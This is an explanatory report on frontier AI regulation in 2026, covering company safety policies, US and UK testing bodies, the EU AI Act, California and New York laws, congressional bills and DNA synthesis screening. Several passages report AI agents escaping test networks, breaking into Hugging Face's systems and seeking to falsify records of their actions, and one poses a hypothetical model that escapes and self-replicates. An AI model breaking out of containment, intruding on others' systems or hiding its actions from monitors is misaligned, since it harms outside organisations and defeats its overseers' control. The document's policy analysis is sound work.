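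This argument has some merit. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only the one with the weakest safeguards. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the risk hardly falls. But each of the five can truthfully make the same argument, so all of them may release models that none would release if it were the only company with one. A promise to pause was meant to prevent this, and it mattered most when keeping it would be expensive.

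Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. If all its competitors had strong safeguards, it would match them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the more likely case, where a competitor is close behind and less careful, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

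In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the companies closely, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but thought it better to say so openly than to break them quietly. He also noted that the company would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

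### The British and American testers

UK AISI has tested how well frontier models can hack and replicate themselves, and what they know about biology and chemistry, and has tried to bypass their safeguards. It sometimes gets much more access than customers do. For example, it tested Claude Mythos Preview while the public could not use it, and OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. When it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers told it to focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech.

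UK AISI is a research body, not a regulator. If a model does alarmingly well, the institute can tell the developer, advise ministers and publish its findings. Publication can help defenders prepare. The NCSC issued a warning on the day the Zero Energy results appeared, but by then GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months.

Like UK AISI, the American centre lacks power, and it has much less money, although most of the leading AI companies are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI.

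In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. The center was to work with companies through voluntary agreements, focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. In autumn 2026, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

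The centre has also lost two directors. The government hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

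In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

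Critics feared that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. An office near the president can more easily get its warnings acted on, but the public has less reason to trust it when it reports that a model is safe, especially if it no longer publishes the evidence.

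### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get access before the public.

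The director of the National Security Agency has the authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that nobody outside the agency could catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. It also called for public criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but probably less than a new agency would.

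The White House announced in early August that it had completed the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments that companies could choose to join. As far as is publicly known, the framework therefore covers only one of the three extreme risks, cyberattacks. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not reach its threshold.

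Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the voluntary AI testing framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials also withheld the measures the government would use to judge a model, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

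Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the terms given to companies, the names of the trusted partners and its legal basis. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused on 30 October to release anything, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The government's index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

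It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But Protect Democracy also requested the legal basis and the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

Secrecy also affects competition. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) pointed out that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A small company can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen. Groups on both the left and the right have called for the rules to be published.

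### The withdrawal of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

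A licence is permission that a company must get before it acts. The arrangement isn't licensing in that sense, because no published rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to ask for permission and the order leaves participation to the companies. But a company that has seen the government remove a competitor's best models has a strong reason to show officials its next one early and to accept their requests. The 30-day review is voluntary, but companies must decide whether to take part knowing that the government could act against them.

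For people who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous release, the episode is partly good news. It showed that the American government can get a model off the market quickly without waiting for Congress. UK AISI, despite its expertise, could not have done this. The action also applied to models that were already available, for which a pre-release review would have come too late.

A power improvised from export law has serious drawbacks, however. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so they address the risk from foreign users better than the risk from an American attacker or a model that acts on its own. They also do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Senate framework of April 2024 would have created licences openly, with a public list of four threats and a public compute threshold. In 2026, by contrast, developers had no public standard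 for which abilities would lead to a model's withdrawal or what they would have to do to get it back.

### Where the decision can fail

Any of these decisions can be wrong if the tests understate what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much. But in the 2024 tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4's success rate more than doubled when it had five tries at each software flaw instead of one.

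More capable models have made the judgement harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. An if-then commitment is much weaker when the people applying it are no longer sure whether its condition has been met.

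The people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations and management decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve each risk report and any resulting plans to release or develop models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

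Anthropic has added some outside checks. The trust can ask for an external review. The policy also requires one when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the company leaves important information out of the public version of its report on that model. Reviewers can see nearly everything and publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. A separate yearly review examines whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether it made the right decision.

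Companies that judge their own models sometimes choose caution. OpenAI delayed valuable training in August, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers. Both companies may have been protecting their reputations as well as the public, but they still made real sacrifices. However, nobody outside the companies can make them show the same restraint when a competitor is about to overtake them.

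A decision about release can also come too late, so MIRI asked in 2024 for tests from training onward. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's reports on models used internally address the period before release. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 come shortly before the first release to partners, by which time a company may already have been using the model for months.

Finally, there is no shared threshold for judging a company's decision. The governments that met in Seoul in 2024 agreed to work towards one, but in 2026 a model with exceptional hacking ability would cross a threshold at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, while the US government would judge it against a secret threshold. Anthropic recommends that third parties, probably through national regulation, decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough.

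## What does the law require of AI developers?

At the end of 2024, the main legal duty aimed at these dangers was an American reporting rule, which ended a few weeks later. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now bind the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three require the company that built a model to make the first assessment of its risks, disclose how it manages them and report certain incidents. Only the European law lets officials take an unsafe model off the market, and they have had that power only since August 2026.

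### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the European market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one American lawmakers have mostly used.

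According to CSET's summary, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

The Act says little about how to carry them out. The details are in a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted its safety chapter, which requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model:

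- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if a model makes them much easier or more harmful
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The chapter lists self-replication as one possible source of loss of control, alongside deception and power-seeking. A signatory therefore has to consider it, even if its safety framework sets no threshold for replication.

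Before release, the company works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an existing one or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most tests, and want evaluators to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

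The company also has to protect the weights against outside criminals, described in the chapter as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group is much less capable than the best state hackers. The company must also protect the weights against insiders, which under the chapter include a model that tries to copy out its own weights.

The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but two companies can still set different limits.

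The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

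### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law omits SB 1047's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and that they hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

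The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
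- evade the control of its developer or user

The oversight condition narrows the cyberattack clause. A criminal who directs a model through an attack is arguably overseeing it, so the clause might not cover the attack, however much damage it did. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which people stepped in at a few decision points, would be a borderline case. The European code has no such condition.

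Autonomous replication could fall under the clause on evading control, but only if it might lead to harm on the required scale. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, much as SB 1047 would have.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using models internally. They choose the thresholds themselves, but breaking their own framework is now illegal. A company can still remove a promise from the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

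Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

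### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act uses the same thresholds as California's law and almost the same wording to define catastrophic risk and reportable incidents. It applies to models that companies develop, release or operate at least partly in New York.

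New York's law differs mainly in who supervises the companies. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and request information that the law doesn't list. Large developers must pay the office's costs and file a statement every two years naming their main owners. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office may matter more than the higher fines, because its funding and rule-making power let it respond to problems that legislators did not foresee.

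| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Most advanced, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
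| Biological weapons | Making attacks much easier or more harmful | Expert-level help | Expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Large, sophisticated attacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Replication | Named as a source of loss of control | Only as a way to evade control | Only as a way to evade control |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
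| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | Yes | No | No |

For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine in Europe would be $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

### Europe's first enforcement case

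Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models, order recalls and impose fines. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests, the companies' agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. The office had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

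Bloomberg has reported that formal investigations could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers on 6 December.

Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to testing, because it exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped.

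The argument is weaker for a model already on sale. The agent in the Hugging Face breach combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased one, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agent did get inside a real company's servers, but the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and these tests were supposed to stay in isolated networks.

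Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the Commission. It says a developer should report a serious incident that results from "the development or use of the model". A recital creates no duty, but it can guide how a court reads the law. Companies that signed the code also agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

A research exemption is reasonable because developers could hardly work if every early experiment needed the same paperwork as a product. But they often test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, so if the exemption covers break-ins during those tests, the law will be weakest when the model is least restrained.

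### Who would have to report a break-in?

A hypothetical case shows how differently the laws work. Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer that has signed the European code is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model escapes the test network, breaks into an outside software company's systems and reads some of its files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer finds out on a Monday.

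In Europe, the developer would have to send the AI Office an initial report by Saturday, because the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. The developer would then have to update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the initial report would be due within two days.

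The developer could still argue that the breach was not serious or that the research exemption applied. A developer that had not signed the code could also argue that the Act itself did not require a report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines these as incidents involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. Reading a few files might not meet that definition.

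In California, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in at all. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

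The first three don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth could apply if the agent had hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, unless the test was designed to bring out that deception. The developer would then have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York's list is the same, but the developer would have 72 hours to report to that state's office, so until Thursday if it recognised the deception on Monday.

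The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, so a similar breach might meet the deception test. But the developer would make that judgement first, and it could reasonably conclude that the deception did not make a catastrophe more likely.

The gap is more serious for autonomous replication. If the agent had copied its own weights to an outside computer and kept running there, the European code would again require a report within five days, because it specifically mentions models that copy out their own weights. Unless the model had also deceived its developer, California and New York would not require a report until someone was hurt or the damage became catastrophic, and by then there could be many copies. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

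### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry
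- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, have not signed this agreement.

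The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

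The accord sets no penalty for noncompliance. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the anger of a government that had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That may be enough to make companies hire auditors, but the public would have no way to find out whether the audits are any good.

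Still, outside auditing goes further than SB 53 requires, since the law only makes a company describe how it uses outside assessors. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. In the hypothetical case, the internal team and the board committee should learn of the break-in, but nobody would have to tell the government.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several stronger measures since 2025 but passed none. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a covered system, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it",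 according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House "kill switch" bill on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a kill switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could face up to $20 million. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

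A direct power of this kind would be more precise than the export controls of June 2026. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, but the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough, as Roll Call explains. However, a kill switch works only on computers the developer controls. It would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on OpenAI's machines, but it would not stop copies of an open-weight model or a model that had already moved to computers outside the developer's control.

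Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, much as they already do in California, and the Commerce Department would be responsible for AI safety. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates and Democrats oppose the bill because this could suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

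Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. This power to block releases was central to the bill that Romney and his colleagues introduced in December 2024. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would also override state laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

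Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants to stop much of the industry's growth instead of supervising it, and in December 2025 he called for a national ban on building new AI data centres. A ban would slow the training of larger models but would not affect the dangerous abilities of existing models.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for a federal law in June 2026. Both companies wanted the law to require developers to test for dangerous abilities, publish the results and submit to outside assessment. They disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

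OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The centre might miss many deadlines unless Congress also gave it the extra money OpenAI wanted.

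Anthropic (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version of its plan, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a developer skipped the required assessments, or if an assessment found a significant risk. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the danger, and it might have to persuade a court first. These limits would protect companies from political interference but make the agency depend heavily on the quality of outside evaluators.

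The companies also disagreed about state laws. OpenAI wanted the federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own proposal. A single national law would be simpler for developers, but replacing state laws before there was a strong federal law would reduce protection.

OpenAI's plan would have required incident reports only for "deployed models", so it would not have covered a hypothetical break-in by an unreleased model during testing. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that included an unreleased model. Anthropic's plan might not have covered the hypothetical break-in either. But it would have required a report within 15 days if someone stole a model's weights or a model copied them out without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt.

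### What moved Congress, and what stopped it

Early in September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that members of both parties began several new efforts within a week. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

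House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". No AI bill had enough support to pass, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Republicans wanted industry to help write the standards, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal one. The House was also about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

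In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire. The change of control matters most in the committees. Cantwell would normally succeed Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would make a weak federal law that overrides state laws less likely. Lieu had already asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan special committee on AI if the party won the House.

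Any bill would still go to Trump for his signature, and his position is hard to predict. About two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, he signed an accord that leaves room for turning its measures into law, but he still said that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

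## What can governments do outside the AI companies?

Rules about releasing a model do little once anyone can download its weights. They also tend to miss small biology models, many of which come from universities and fall below most compute thresholds. But people who use AI to cause harm need other things too, such as DNA or an unpatched software flaw, and a system that copies itself needs computers to run on. Governments can make these harder to get, whichever model is involved.

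### Open-weight models

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the models rather than restrict them. The agency assessed marginal risk, which is the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and limit access if the risk became high enough.

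This advice fitted the evidence in 2024, when neither of the trials from that January had found a clear effect on planning a biological attack. It also fitted the market, because the leading open-weight model, Llama 3.1, came from Meta, an American company that Congress could regulate. Its weakness was that by the time monitoring shows a published model is dangerous, officials can't recall it, though they can restrict the next one.

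By 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, among them GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen models. An American ban on publishing weights would not bind their developers and might push American users towards Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. Officials could still keep Chinese models off government computers, which may protect official data but would not stop attackers from using the models.

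Governments can now monitor closed models to prepare for attacks. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months at hacking. When a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability, officials can therefore plan on attackers soon having it without safeguards. AISI measured this gap only for hacking, so it is a poor guide to biology.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

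Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. In 2006 journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted them properly. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credit this episode, among others, with drawing attention to the problem. They describe the order as the main point at which someone can stop a dangerous design from becoming physical material.

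The supplier, or a specialist company working for it, first compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing. A match is called a sequence of concern. Staff then have to find out who wants it and why, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may order the same sequence.

American, British, industry and international guidance issued in 2024 largely agrees on how suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids should screen customers, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026). Under this guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If a customer orders a sequence of concern, they should also check that the customer is a legitimate scientist with a legitimate use for it. If the customer is a reseller, somebody has to check the final user.

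These checks are difficult. A supplier might look for an email address that matches the customer's university, but researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses. Many customers write only "research purposes" when asked what the DNA is for. Approval from a biosafety officer would settle many cases, but some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Carter and colleagues also describe a workshop where a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge flagged sequences from several organisms and gained new respect for the people who do it every day.

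The checks also cost money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking legitimacy and names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. A supplier that skips the checks can charge slightly less and deliver sooner.

### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, as Biden's order had required. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy their synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it, although suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. From October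 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, told visitors to wait for the new version. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

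The new policy is stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will test suppliers and software with mock attacks. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

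The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must block any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but doesn't require them to, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned that people could misuse these machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any.

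The larger gap is that the rules bind only people who take federal research money. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens does not use it, and an attacker is unlikely to. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. NIST's duties also depend on funding that it may not get. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

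Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a particular dangerous order, 28 per cent of suppliers would miss it. Someone who tried four suppliers at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one that missed the order, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one recognised it. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore do more good than refusing them, provided that somebody investigates quickly.

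Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from working out which suppliers are lax. The new policy may make this information harder to hide. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers so that scientists know where to buy. Anyone can then look for suppliers that are not on the list.

### The bills on DNA

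In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked in June 2026 for compulsory screening. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had introduced in January, would require it of anyone who sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, regardless of who funds the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would also test suppliers at random times. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000.

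The bill also covers customers who split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Suppliers could submit information on suspect orders to a shared system that compares them without exposing customers' confidential designs. Kevin Esvelt of MIT named split orders as a weakness of the November policy.

Large DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, endorse the bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. They have a commercial reason to, because many already pay for screening and some of their competitors don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that compulsory screening could favour big companies over small ones. They also estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

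A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, would have NIST bring companies, universities and nonprofits together to agree on best practices, according to the text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July. NTI wants the two stronger bills merged and passed early in the new Congress. It also wants the merged bill to cover sales to foreign customers, which the Senate bill leaves out.

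### Biological tools, data and laboratories

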